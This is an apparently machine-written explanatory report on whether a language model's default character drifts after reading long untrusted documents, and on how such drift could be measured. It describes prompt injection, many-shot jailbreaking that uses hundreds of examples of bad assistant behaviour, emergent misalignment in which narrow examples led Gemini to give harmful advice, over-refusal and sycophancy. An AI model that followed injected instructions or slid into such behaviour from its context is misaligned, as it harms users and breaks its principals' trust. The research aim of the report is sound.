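# Does a Language Model's Default Character Survive Reading Long Untrusted Documents?

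## What is a model's default character, and what would it mean for it to survive?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train these programs further so that they answer as an assistant with recognisable values, a certain manner and some things it will not do. A model's default character is the character it shows when nobody has asked it to play a role. Research papers often call this the assistant persona.

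Assistants now read a lot of text that neither the company nor the user wrote, including contracts, web pages, code, other people's emails and sometimes whole books. Most of it is harmless, but it may still change how the model later behaves on unrelated matters.

Suppose a user uploads a 300-page polemic against the private car, whose author is scornful, certain of everything and writes in very short sentences. The user asks for a summary, and the model writes a good one. The user then says their brother wants to borrow money and asks whether to lend it, which is unrelated to the book. If the model's character has survived the book, it will give the same sort of advice it would have given without reading it.

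### How a text predictor comes to have a character

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. During pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) until its predictions fit an enormous body of human writing. Many different people wrote that text, and some grasp of who is writing makes the next line of a sermon or a forum argument easier to predict. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate diverse characters in pre-training, and that a second stage, post-training, draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

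In practice, a conversation is like a script with two parts. Anthropic explains in plain language that the request goes into the user's turn, and the model completes the Assistant's turn by simulating how that character would respond. Post-training promotes replies in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones. OpenAI similarly explains in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, that a language model can continue any input, but that OpenAI tunes its own models on conversations and designs them to play only one participant. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 edition changed this participant's name from "the assistant" to "GPT".

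The persona selection model is a hypothesis, but everything below requires only that the default character is a learned way of completing one speaker's turns, and that the same network could complete them in many other ways.

### One context, several kinds of message

A model's context is all the text it has available when it answers, and its context window is the most text it can hold, counted in tokens. A context typically opens with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from whoever runs the application. The rest consists of the user's messages, the model's own replies, any documents, and the results of tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. OpenAI gives each message a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that records where it came from. But it describes the user role as partly a "catch-all" for data, so the polemic may well be in the user's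 own message.

The application then joins all of this, including the role labels, into a single sequence. The model learned in training how much importance to give the labels, but they do not isolate one part of the sequence from another. When the question about the brother arrives, the model computes its answer from the whole sequence, including the polemic. It could not have summarised the book if it didn't work this way. Reading does not change the model's weights, so any effect the book has lasts only while the book, or something the model derived from it, remains in the context.

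Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should think and act, provides a rough estimate of how many tokens fit on a page. The programmer Simon Willison put it at more than 35,000 tokens (Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*), and Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, gives its length as 84 pages. That is a little over 400 tokens a page, which puts the polemic at about 125,000 tokens. The figures below are estimates at the same rate, and they assume ten tokens per line of code.

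| Route | Example | Rough token count |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | One 300-page book | 125,000 |
| Retrieval | Ten passages of a page each | 4,000 |
| Browsing | Fifty web pages, each five pages long in print | 100,000 |
| Code repository | 50,000 lines | 500,000 |
| Inbox | 1,000 emails of half a page | 200,000 |

Retrieval here means retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a collection and places the best matches in the context before the model answers. The last three routes mostly apply to agents, which are models that call tools and read the results in a loop until a task is done. A user who uploads a book has at least chosen it, but an agent may open fifty pages that no person has looked at. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots" as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the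 user connects, so text can reach them without anyone handing it over.

Long sessions can exceed the model's context window. In ChatGPT, OpenAI cuts the history of a very long conversation, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. The alternative is compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the session can continue. In the example, compaction would remove the 300 pages but leave a summary of them in the model's own words. If the author's slant got into that summary, it would no longer be marked as the author's.

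### Benign documents and prompt injection

Some documents try to give the model orders. For example, an attacker might hide a line in a web page telling any assistant that reads it to search the user's email and send private data to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection, and developers train and test models against it. OpenAI trained *GPT-Red* (2026), for instance, to find such weaknesses automatically, partly because the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Prompt injection is outside the scope of this report.

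A benign document is harmless in content and contains no instructions aimed at the model, though it may be full of instructions to its human readers. The polemic may tell them to sell their cars and shout at the council, but a model that summarises these demands is not obeying them. Benign documents and documents containing injected instructions are both untrusted, in the sense that their authors have no authority over the model. A filter that looks for injected instructions would rightly pass the polemic, so a good defence against injection does not ensure that the model's next answer will be unaffected by 300 pages of scorn.

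### Values, register and refusals

Character is too loose a word to test, and it helps to divide it into three things that can move separately.

Expressed values are what the model treats as important when it gives advice or an opinion. When advising on the loan, it might normally weigh the brother's need against the user's own security and the risk to the relationship. After reading the book, it might treat all dependence as weakness. Register is the formality, hedging, length and warmth of the reply, and how readily the model states preferences. The model could give the same advice as before but in curt sentences without hedging. Refusals concern which requests the model declines. If the user then asks for help getting into the brother's bank account to check for debts, the model should decline, whatever it has just read.

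A model can also become more likely to refuse. If an angry book made it wary, it might decline to draft a firm letter to the brother, which is over-refusal. Anthropic considers this a real drawback, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" from the company's perspective.

The line between values and register is not sharp. When OpenAI last revised its Model Spec, in October 2026, it removed most of its detailed style guidance, along with separate sections headed with injunctions to love humanity and to be curious. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a style that one can retire (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The loan example raises the same problem. A colder answer may be only a change of manner, or it may mean that the model now gives the brother's interests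 less weight, and a single reply is often not enough to tell which.

### Proper changes and drift

Some changes in a model's behavior after reading a document are appropriate. If the author reports last year's road deaths and the user later asks about road safety, the model should use the figure, with some caution because the source is partisan. If the user wants the summary in the author's own voice, the model should adopt the author's scorn, but only in the summary. If the author makes a good case that free parking pushes up rents, the model can reasonably give that argument some weight in a later discussion of parking, as long as it can explain why.

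Drift is a change in behaviour that nobody asked for, caused by the accumulated context. A model has drifted if, after reading a book about cars, it writes that only fools lend to family. No one with authority requested the new tone or opinion, and nothing in the book supports either. These two checks, for authority and relevance, are enough to classify most cases.

Relevance alone is too generous a test, since an argument deserves weight for its quality and a long book can repeat a weak one forty times. If the fortieth repetition moves the model further on parking policy, that shift is drift even though the topic is relevant. General moral arguments are harder to classify. Suppose the book's author maintains that nobody may burden others for the sake of convenience. That principle could apply to the loan, and reasonable people would disagree about whether a model that applied it was weighing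 an argument or had fallen under the book's influence. It matters a good deal whether the model names the argument, because the user can then reject it.

The user's choice of book might also be a clue to the tone they want. Someone who uploads 300 pages of blunt prose may like blunt prose and welcome a blunt answer about the brother, or they may be reviewing a book they hated.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

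Both companies publish what they want from their models here, and both admit that the models fall short of it. Askell and colleagues divide the parties to a conversation into principals, whose instructions carry weight, and everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and so are the reports that copies of Claude return to another copy directing them. Claude should treat any instructions inside these inputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not carry them out, but it should consider their presence when deciding how to act on what its principals want.

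The rule for claims is looser, and Claude should use good judgment about which ones to trust. It may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool, but should be sceptical of an unreliable website. By that standard, it should double-check the polemic's statistics.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 edition, root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines, which are weak defaults. Tool results, quoted or untrusted text, and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. The model should ignore instructions in these unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them. It should also not let them influence how it interprets higher-level principles, even if they offer a moral or logical argument for doing so. This applies to both the book and the model's own summary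 of it. OpenAI has since revised the document, but Mowshowitz, who compared the edition of 29 October 2026 with an earlier one, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

Guidelines are the weak point because a user or developer can override them implicitly, and OpenAI allows the model to infer this from contextual cues. OpenAI's example is a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the default against swearing. A book is also context, though not a request, and the new edition has a subsection on this kind of inference. According to the German technology site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI now tells the model not to use context "merely because it is available", not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and never to let an inferred preference outrank an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.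 So the model should not conclude from one uploaded book that the user wants bluntness from now on.

Askell and colleagues are firmest about safety. They want Claude's disposition not to undermine human oversight to withstand its own ethical mistakes and other people's attempts to argue it into harmful behaviour. Claude must also keep to a short list of hard constraints, even if it becomes convinced that ethics requires otherwise. According to a web summary of the document, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Claude's psychological stability is grounded in its values, so it can stay steady without metaphysical certainty about what it is. Claude's manner is less fixed, since operators may give it a persona and adjust its defaults within Anthropic's policies. The author of an uploaded book has no authority to do either, because they are not an operator.

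Most of these rules cover the instructions in a document or the evidence it provides. The polemic's tone is neither, so the loan question is awkward for both companies. The closest match is a principle in OpenAI's new subsection, which OpenAI wrote with memories and personalisation in mind. KIberblick reports the principle as saying that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without those features. The user with the brother could fairly expect the same about the book.

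## How can an effect of reading be measured?

The user who asked about lending money to their brother sees only one answer, and can't compare it with the one the model would have given without the polemic. An experimenter can get both. They put the same questions to the same model with and without the document in its context, score all the answers on one scale, and take the difference:

*effect = mean score under the control − mean score after the document*

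In the control condition, the context contains something else in place of the document or, in the simplest case, nothing. If a high score means that the model is behaving as it does by default, a positive effect means that the model has moved away from its default character.

Suppose a rater scores the warmth of advice from 0 to 3, and the experimenter asks about five personal matters, including the loan. (All the numbers about the polemic in this section are invented.) With no document, the answers score 2.8, 2.6, 2.4, 3.0 and 2.7, an average of 2.7. After the polemic, they score 2.4, 2.0, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1, an average of 2.2. The effect is 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5 points. Because each question appears in both conditions, the experimenter can also calculate the drop for each one. The five drops range from 0.1 to 0.8, and their spread gives a standard error of about 0.12, so the average drop is about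 four times its standard error.

Averages can hide changes that cancel out. If the polemic made the model refuse ten more harmless requests and ten fewer harmful ones, the total number of refusals would stay the same, although the model would have got worse in both respects. Experimenters need to score refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately.

An effect of reading can be measured with existing questions. In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed an invented conversation history before each question from four existing benchmarks, covering mathematical reasoning, health and safety. Across nine models, performance fell considerably on three of the four. The histories contained hints about who the user was, or text meant to elicit flattery, so this was a harsher test than harmless reading. But the same method would work with a book in place of the conversation.

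### How many answers change anyway

A model picks each token partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently even when the context hasn't changed. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor. Reading has a measurable effect only if answers differ more often than this when a document is added to the context.

Suppose the experimenter asks 100 yes-or-no questions, and 18 of the answers flip after the polemic. If 10 answers also flip when the experimenter asks the same questions twice with no document, then chance accounts for more than half of the 18. Only the other 8 percentage points could come from the polemic, and even those are doubtful because the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. With 1,000 questions and the same rates, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the 8-point excess would be clear.

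The direction of the flips also helps distinguish drift from chance, because chance flips go both ways about equally often. If 15 of the 18 answers went from "lend" to "don't lend" and only three went the other way, that would be much better evidence of drift than nine each way.

*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) provides a real example of a noise floor. NinjaHawk asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day to find out whether it got worse after release. Accuracy over three ten-day windows was 58.4%, 59.2% and 57.1%. Each change from the first window had a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so neither could be distinguished from noise.

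NinjaHawk had screened 2,336 questions, asking each one four times, and Opus 5.5 was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. A small change in the model would not show up on those, so the 78 were questions that it sometimes missed. In a drift test, too, questions on which the model wavers are the most sensitive, but they overstate how often a book would change the answers that ordinary users get.

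### What each control rules out

If the control is an empty context, the 0.5-point drop in warmth could have several causes. The model might be less warm after any 125,000 tokens. It might also be reacting to real prose, to a whole book or to the subject of cars. Each control in the table is more like the polemic than the one before it, so the drop that remains has fewer possible explanations.

| Control | Warmth score | Drop to the polemic's 2.2 | What it rules out as the cause |
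|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 2.7 | 0.5 | Chance, with enough repeats |
| Filler: meaningless text of the same length | 2.6 | 0.4 | Length alone |
| Random real text: passages from many sources | 2.5 | 0.3 | Reading real language |
| Unrelated document: a beekeeping manual | 2.5 | 0.3 | Reading one long, coherent work |
| On-topic document: a neutral report on cars | 2.4 | 0.2 | The subject |

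On these numbers, less than half of the drop comes from anything specific to the polemic. An experimenter who compared the polemic only with the empty context would have attributed the whole drop to the author's scorn. The remaining 0.2 points could come from the book's arguments or its tone. Separating those would take another version of the book that makes the same arguments politely.

Pages of meaningless filler are unusual in a conversation, so a model might treat them as a fault and answer more stiffly than usual. The filler score would then be a poor baseline, and the measured size of the effect would be wrong. Real but unrelated text guards against this, so it is best to use both kinds of text.

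The right control also depends on the purpose of the measurement. A researcher who wants to know why the model changed needs the lower rows of the table. A company deciding whether its assistant should read books during personal conversations needs the top row, because its users will get the full 0.5-point drop whatever the cause.

### Length, position and message role

A 300-page book in the user's message differs from a two-page web page in a tool result in at least length and message role, and often in position. If the model drifts after the book but not after the web page, the comparison can't show which difference was responsible, so the experimenter has to change one at a time.

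Length is hard to test on its own because cutting the polemic to 30 pages also removes most of its arguments, so a fair test needs several different extracts. To test position, the experimenter can move the book to the start of the session and put neutral text between it and the question, which keeps the total length the same. To test role, they can put the same words in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result.

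There is some evidence that the message role in which text appears matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) compares long-running agents whose assigned persona is still in the system prompt with agents whose persona survives only in the conversation. Agents kept their persona particularly reliably when it was still in the system prompt. Otherwise, whether they kept it depended on what happened next in the conversation. The experiment tested instructions rather than books, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result for one message role holds for another.

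Three lengths, three positions and three roles make 27 combinations. With 50 questions per combination and five answers per question, testing one model on one document requires 6,750 answers, not counting controls.

Each question should also go to a fresh copy of the session. Otherwise the model's earlier answers stay in the context, and it may just stay consistent with them. An unexpected question could also disrupt an agent's work, so in *ContextEcho*, a study of long coding sessions, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) put their questions to a copy and then discard it.

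### Seven ways to score an answer

The experimenter still has to turn answers into numbers. None of the seven main instruments for doing this measures values, register and refusals equally well.

| Instrument | Example after the polemic | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The model rates "I am considerate" from 1 to 5 | Cheap, with established scales | Records only self-description |
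| Forced choice | Lend, decline or offer a smaller sum | Easy to score | The model's usual answer may not be an option |
| Tool choice | An agent sends the brother a curt message or checks with the user first | Records an action | One action can have many causes |
| Refusal test | A request to get into the brother's bank account, and one for a firm letter | Close to what matters for safety | Clear-cut requests may not register small changes |
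| Text statistics | Counts of hedges and words per sentence | The same text always gets the same score | Misses meaning |
| Model judge | Another model scores warmth from 0 to 3 | Can score open-ended advice | Depends on the judge |
| Internal reading | Position along an activation direction, a direction in the network's internal numbers that tracks a trait | Needs no judge | Needs access to the network, and its meaning is uncertain |

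Questionnaires are the easiest to run, but they can miss a change that an observer would notice. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing models' self-reports with observers' ratings of the same trait. They gave seven models personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), and left a fourth group with no persona. Each model then talked for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model rated itself on a 12-item questionnaire, and three model judges rated the conversation so far on the matching observer form. Both forms are scored from 0 to 36.

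The models' self-reports hardly changed, but observers' ratings fell. For the high-ADHD persona, the average self-report was 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while the observers' average fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For the moderate persona, self-reports stayed at 16.8 and observers' ratings fell from 13.2 to 10.8. An experimenter who used only the self-report questionnaire would have missed the decline.

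The fall may have causes other than fading personas. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the talk may have moved to topics where ADHD doesn't show, that the neutral partner gave the models little to react to, and that judges may average over a longer text. The judges also agreed less as the conversations went on, and their reliability score fell from 0.83 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Five psychologists rated 20 short narratives on the same form, and their averages matched the judges' very closely, at 0.95, but they did not rate the long conversations.

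It is also a study of assigned personas, with no documents, so not all of it applies here. When these models answered the questionnaire, their context included a description of the persona, which they could more or less copy. A default character usually comes with no such description. And if an assigned persona fades towards ordinary behaviour, the model is probably moving closer to its default character, whereas reading a book might move it further away.

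The gap between self-report and behaviour does apply to default models, because it also appeared without a persona. In a separate experiment, each model wrote one account of a typical workday. Models with no persona gave themselves an average ADHD score of 14.7, while observers gave their accounts 2.2. So a default model can report traits that its writing barely shows. A steady questionnaire score after the polemic would therefore be weak evidence that the model's advice to the user was unaffected.

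One remedy is to test the same trait in several ways. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) does this for models that simulate users. The model answers a personality questionnaire five times, with the items in a different order each time, and its score is the median. It then chooses between courses of action in short scenarios and writes open-ended answers, which a judge scores three times. If the choices and the open-ended answers both match the questionnaire, the result is less likely to be due to the format of any one test. A drift study could run all three tests before and after the model reads the book.

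### Can the judge be trusted?

In practice, users get open-ended advice, and a model judge is usually the only affordable way to score a lot of it. Some of a judge's errors don't change the measured effect. If the same judge scores both conditions and rates every response 0.3 points too low, both means are 0.3 points too low, and subtracting one from the other removes the error.

Having one judge score the same output five times is of limited use, because scores vary more between judges than between runs of the same judge. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports on agent benchmarks that GPT-5.5 graded twice and Claude Opus 4.8 graded once. Up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs, but these flips explained almost none of the variation in scores, whereas the choice of judge explained between 11% and 24%.

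The subtraction fails when the document changes some other feature of the answers that affects the judge's scores. If the polemic makes answers shorter and the judge favors long ones, the scores will fall even if the advice is just as kind. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) shows that even the direction of a measured effect can depend on the judge. In that study, a Qwen model did the same tasks with and without an assigned expert persona, and four judges from different model families scored 200 pairs of responses. By all four judges' scores, the persona helped the model follow procedures (by 0.49 to 0.63 points) and made it somewhat more likely to invent things. But with the persona, correctness improved slightly according to the Qwen and Gemini judges and declined according to the GPT and Claude judges. The judges split the same way on whether the model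 stayed consistent from turn to turn.

The sizes of those effects don't carry over to reading, because a persona is an instruction, unlike a benign document. The problem with the judges does carry over, because reading effects are measured with the same paired subtraction. A drift result from one judge might have the opposite sign with another, so it deserves much more confidence if judges from several families agree or if simple statistics of the text show a change in the same direction.

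A judge can also fail to detect the change being measured. *S²-MAS* (2026), a project that simulates large populations, tested two judges by deleting known details from descriptions of people and checking whether each judge's score fell by at least a point. GLM's score did in all 24 cases, and DeepSeek's did in two. A simple equivalent for drift is to rewrite some of the model's normal answers in a colder tone and check whether the judge scores them lower. If it doesn't, its finding of "no drift" is very weak evidence that the model's character hasn't changed.

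It also helps to ask the judge about one thing at a time. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) compares rating how well a reply fits a persona overall with rating separate aspects, such as stance and style. On hard cases, a Llama judge reached 0.58 with overall scores, on a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.71 to 0.76 with separate aspects.

Measuring a model's internal activity avoids the need for judges, but it doesn't show whether a change was proper. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far this activity moves from the model's usual assistant state during a conversation. Google's Gemma 2 moved away from that state during some writing tasks, probably because users had asked for particular creative voices. A requested change isn't drift by the definition used here, but telling whether a change was requested requires reading the conversation.

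### How long a finding stays true

Even a careful experiment can be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The original findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Губайловский's article for the Russian site TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on every model and fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

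By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% (three findings) had become stronger. Expiry describes the trend across models, so an expired effect can still be strong in a particular model.

Several of the findings are close to the subject of drift:

| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models miss facts in the middle of a long context | Expired |
| Models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them | Expired |
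| Models have trouble with instructions spread over several turns | Weakened |
| Models are susceptible to prompt injection | Weakened |
| Models are susceptible to jailbreaks (attempts to talk them out of their limits) | Weakened |
| Models' praise follows the user's stated preference | Strengthened |

Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception no longer hold, but sycophancy persists. Newer models are better at keeping to a correct answer under pressure but more inclined to praise what the user already likes. Models used as judges now have a weaker preference for longer answers but a stronger one for their own output, which is another reason not to let a model score its own drift.

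Drift may have shrunk or grown since it was measured in 2024 and 2025. If models drifted because they lost track of earlier instructions in a long context, the effect has probably shrunk along with other failures of that sort. But a model might also drift because it treats a book as a clue to what the user wants to hear. That kind of drift is most similar to praising whatever the user prefers, and it may well have grown.

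Publication delays add to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them journal articles, and finds that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. For preprints in 2024, the median was 226 days. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 journal article in which doctoral students outperformed generative AI on written exam questions. The article tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

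Some kinds of claim go out of date faster than others, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out. A ranking of models can be wrong after one new release, while a finding about how people use them may hold for years. The exact size of a drift effect probably goes out of date quickly, as rankings do. The 3.5-point fall in *Stable Personas*, for instance, comes from December 2025 data on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and may not hold for current ones. The need to check self-reports against behaviour should last longer, because a questionnaire and an observer measure different things in any model.

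## Do documents act on a model the way examples of behaviour do?

Examples are the best-documented way for a context to change a model's behaviour. A model shown ten English words with their French translations, and then an eleventh English word, will translate it into French without being told to. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its context without any change to its weights. Models can pick up manner as well as tasks this way, so after twenty questions with curt answers, a model is likely to answer the next one curtly.

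The polemic against the car contains no questions to an assistant or answers from one, so it is not a set of examples. But the model reads documents and examples as one sequence of tokens, and it might treat 300 pages of scorn as a sample of how to talk. If it does, research on examples would help predict how much the advice about the brother changes. If the model treats the book only as information about what its author thinks, that research is mostly irrelevant.

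### How the number of examples matters

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied in-context learning as a way around safety training. They filled the context with up to several hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant behaved badly, then asked the model a new question. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, roughly 128 examples were enough to make all five models they tested answer as such a personality would.

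Those models date from 2023, and Queen and Zou have since found that models have become less susceptible to jailbreaks, so the figures are out of date. The shape of the curve is more useful, because Anil and colleagues found the same shape on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes it as apparently a general property of in-context learning.

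The curve tracks the negative log-probability of a reply that continues the pattern. This is zero if the model is certain to give that reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it follows a power law:

*−log P = C × n^(−α) + K*

Here P is the probability of the reply and n is the number of examples. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast the curve falls as examples accumulate, and K is the curve's lower limit, however many examples are added.

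Suppose the examples are curt answers, with invented values of C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one example, the negative log-probability of a particular curt reply is 4, so its probability is e^(−4), or about 1.8%. With four examples, the negative log-probability falls to 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the probability rises to 14%. Sixteen examples give 37%, 64 give 61% and 256 give 78%. Each doubling of n cuts the negative log-probability by 29% (a factor of 2^(−0.5), or 0.71). If K were 0.5, the probability could never exceed 61%.

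The same arithmetic also applies outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a power law to the errors of models that learn tasks from example videos, and in one case the error falls by 5.9% with each doubling.

The variety of the examples also mattered. When Anil and colleagues tried to elicit deceptive answers, examples of discrimination alone failed, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked. A book about cars would be a narrow set of examples, so this evidence suggests it wouldn't much affect advice about brothers. Later work on other models, described below, gives more reason to worry about narrow examples.

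### Does training move the starting point or the slope?

Training could make a model resist examples in two ways. It could raise C, so that the unwanted behaviour starts out less likely, or reduce α, so that each further example has less effect. The table shows both, using the invented numbers above.

| Examples | Before training | C doubled to 8 | α reduced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
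| 16 | 37% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

Doubling C looks excellent in a test with one example, but a context four times as long cancels the benefit. Only a lower α gives lasting protection, which matters a lot when contexts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the starting point and left α unchanged. Training the model specifically to give harmless replies after as many as ten bad examples had the same effect. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The trained version was less likely to behave unsafely at the start, but enough examples still brought out the unsafe behaviour.

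Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) disagree in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They replicated the power law on the assistant version of the same Llama model, then trained it on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a long run of bad examples followed by a proper reply, and others were ordinary chats or harmless pattern-learning tasks. On a test where the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, training changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. With 48 examples in the context, two model judges rated 3% to 4% of the model's replies appropriate before this training and 97% to 100% after it. The trained model learned harmless patterns from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

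Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training examples, which came in several formats. Length may be another reason. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 insults and tested on 48, so they never tested their model on a longer run than it had trained on. Its context window was 8,192 tokens, about a fifteenth of the polemic's length. On one of their other tests some slope remained, and they projected that the model would begin to follow the examples at around 256, which would need a window four times as large.

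The training protected one part of the model's default character but changed another, its manner. In long, harmless chats, the trained model explained less and used fewer lists, and judges comparing replies side by side tended to prefer those of the model without this training. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied training conversations would reduce these changes.

### Examples as evidence about a character

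One explanation for the curve is that the model treats each example as evidence about which character it is playing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this into a formula for the odds that the model answers as some other character would:

*log(P / (1 − P)) = b + g × n^s*

The starting belief, b, is negative for characters the model would not normally play. The strength of each example is g, and s is less than 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones. With b = −4, g = 1 and s = 0.5 (again invented), the probability is 1.8% with no examples, 12% with four, 50% with 16, 88% with 36 and 98% with 64. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, so a model can seem unaffected by the early examples and then change quickly.

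Bigelow and colleagues tested this on three small models with 7 to 9 billion weights, asking whether various statements were something the model would say. On held-out data from Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. Some of the characters were harmless, such as one that believes life has no meaning, and the researchers also tested traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science. In-context learning can therefore shift expressed values as well as break safety rules. However, Arora and colleagues found that rival formulas that don't assume models weigh evidence in this way fit real models about equally well, so the good fit doesn't prove that they do.

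If the explanation is right, a text's effect on a model's manner depends largely on whose character the text is evidence about. Twenty curt answers from an assistant are evidence that the assistant is curt, but three hundred scornful pages by another author are evidence about that author, so they should not change the manner of a model that keeps the two speakers apart. Testing whether models do this requires presenting the same words both as the assistant's earlier answers and as a document by someone else.

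### The same advice as examples and as documents

The closest experiment comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to unrelated matters. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original case, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code.

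That involved changing the model's weights. Afonin and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, showed that narrow examples in the context can have the same effect without training. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect. But their prompts both showed the model bad advice and invited it to continue as the adviser, so either could have caused the effect.

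Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, compared documents with examples of behaviour by presenting the same eight pieces of bad advice in both forms, with the same wording and order. The advice was either on risky investments or on extreme sports. In one version, each piece was an assistant's reply to a user's question, and the context ended with a new question for the assistant to answer. In the other, the advice appeared as excerpts from documents for the model to consult, without the original questions.

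Liu and colleagues then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. A model judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how safe and decent it was, and a coherent reply that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. They did this with ten different sets of eight items for each subject, which gave 640 replies per version.

| Subject of the advice | As examples | As documents | Gap (percentage points) |
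|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |

The gap was positive for all ten sets in both subjects. Removing every question about money, danger, health or crime hardly shrank it, so the effect of narrow examples did spread to unrelated topics here, unlike in the earlier jailbreaking work. After the examples, for instance, Gemini recommended that a user who felt isolated after moving abroad break off contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the language and meeting people. Human raters who did not know which version they were reading found much the same gap.

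### An invitation to continue

The two versions differed in more than one respect, since the documents had a header and lacked the question-and-answer form. Liu and colleagues therefore presented the same investment advice in eight ways and collected 128 replies for each.

| How the eight items appeared | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| The same documents without the header | 0.0% |
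| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Examples ending in a space for the assistant's answer | 37.5% |
| The log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| The documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

Continuation framing, which presents text as behaviour to continue rather than material to consult, took the documents from no measurable effect to the largest effect in the table. The header and the question-and-answer form made little difference.

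The content also mattered. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to continue the style of safe documents of matching length, none of its replies were misaligned, compared with 54.3% when the documents were harmful. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce this pattern, as the request was to keep the text's style, attitude and decision rule.

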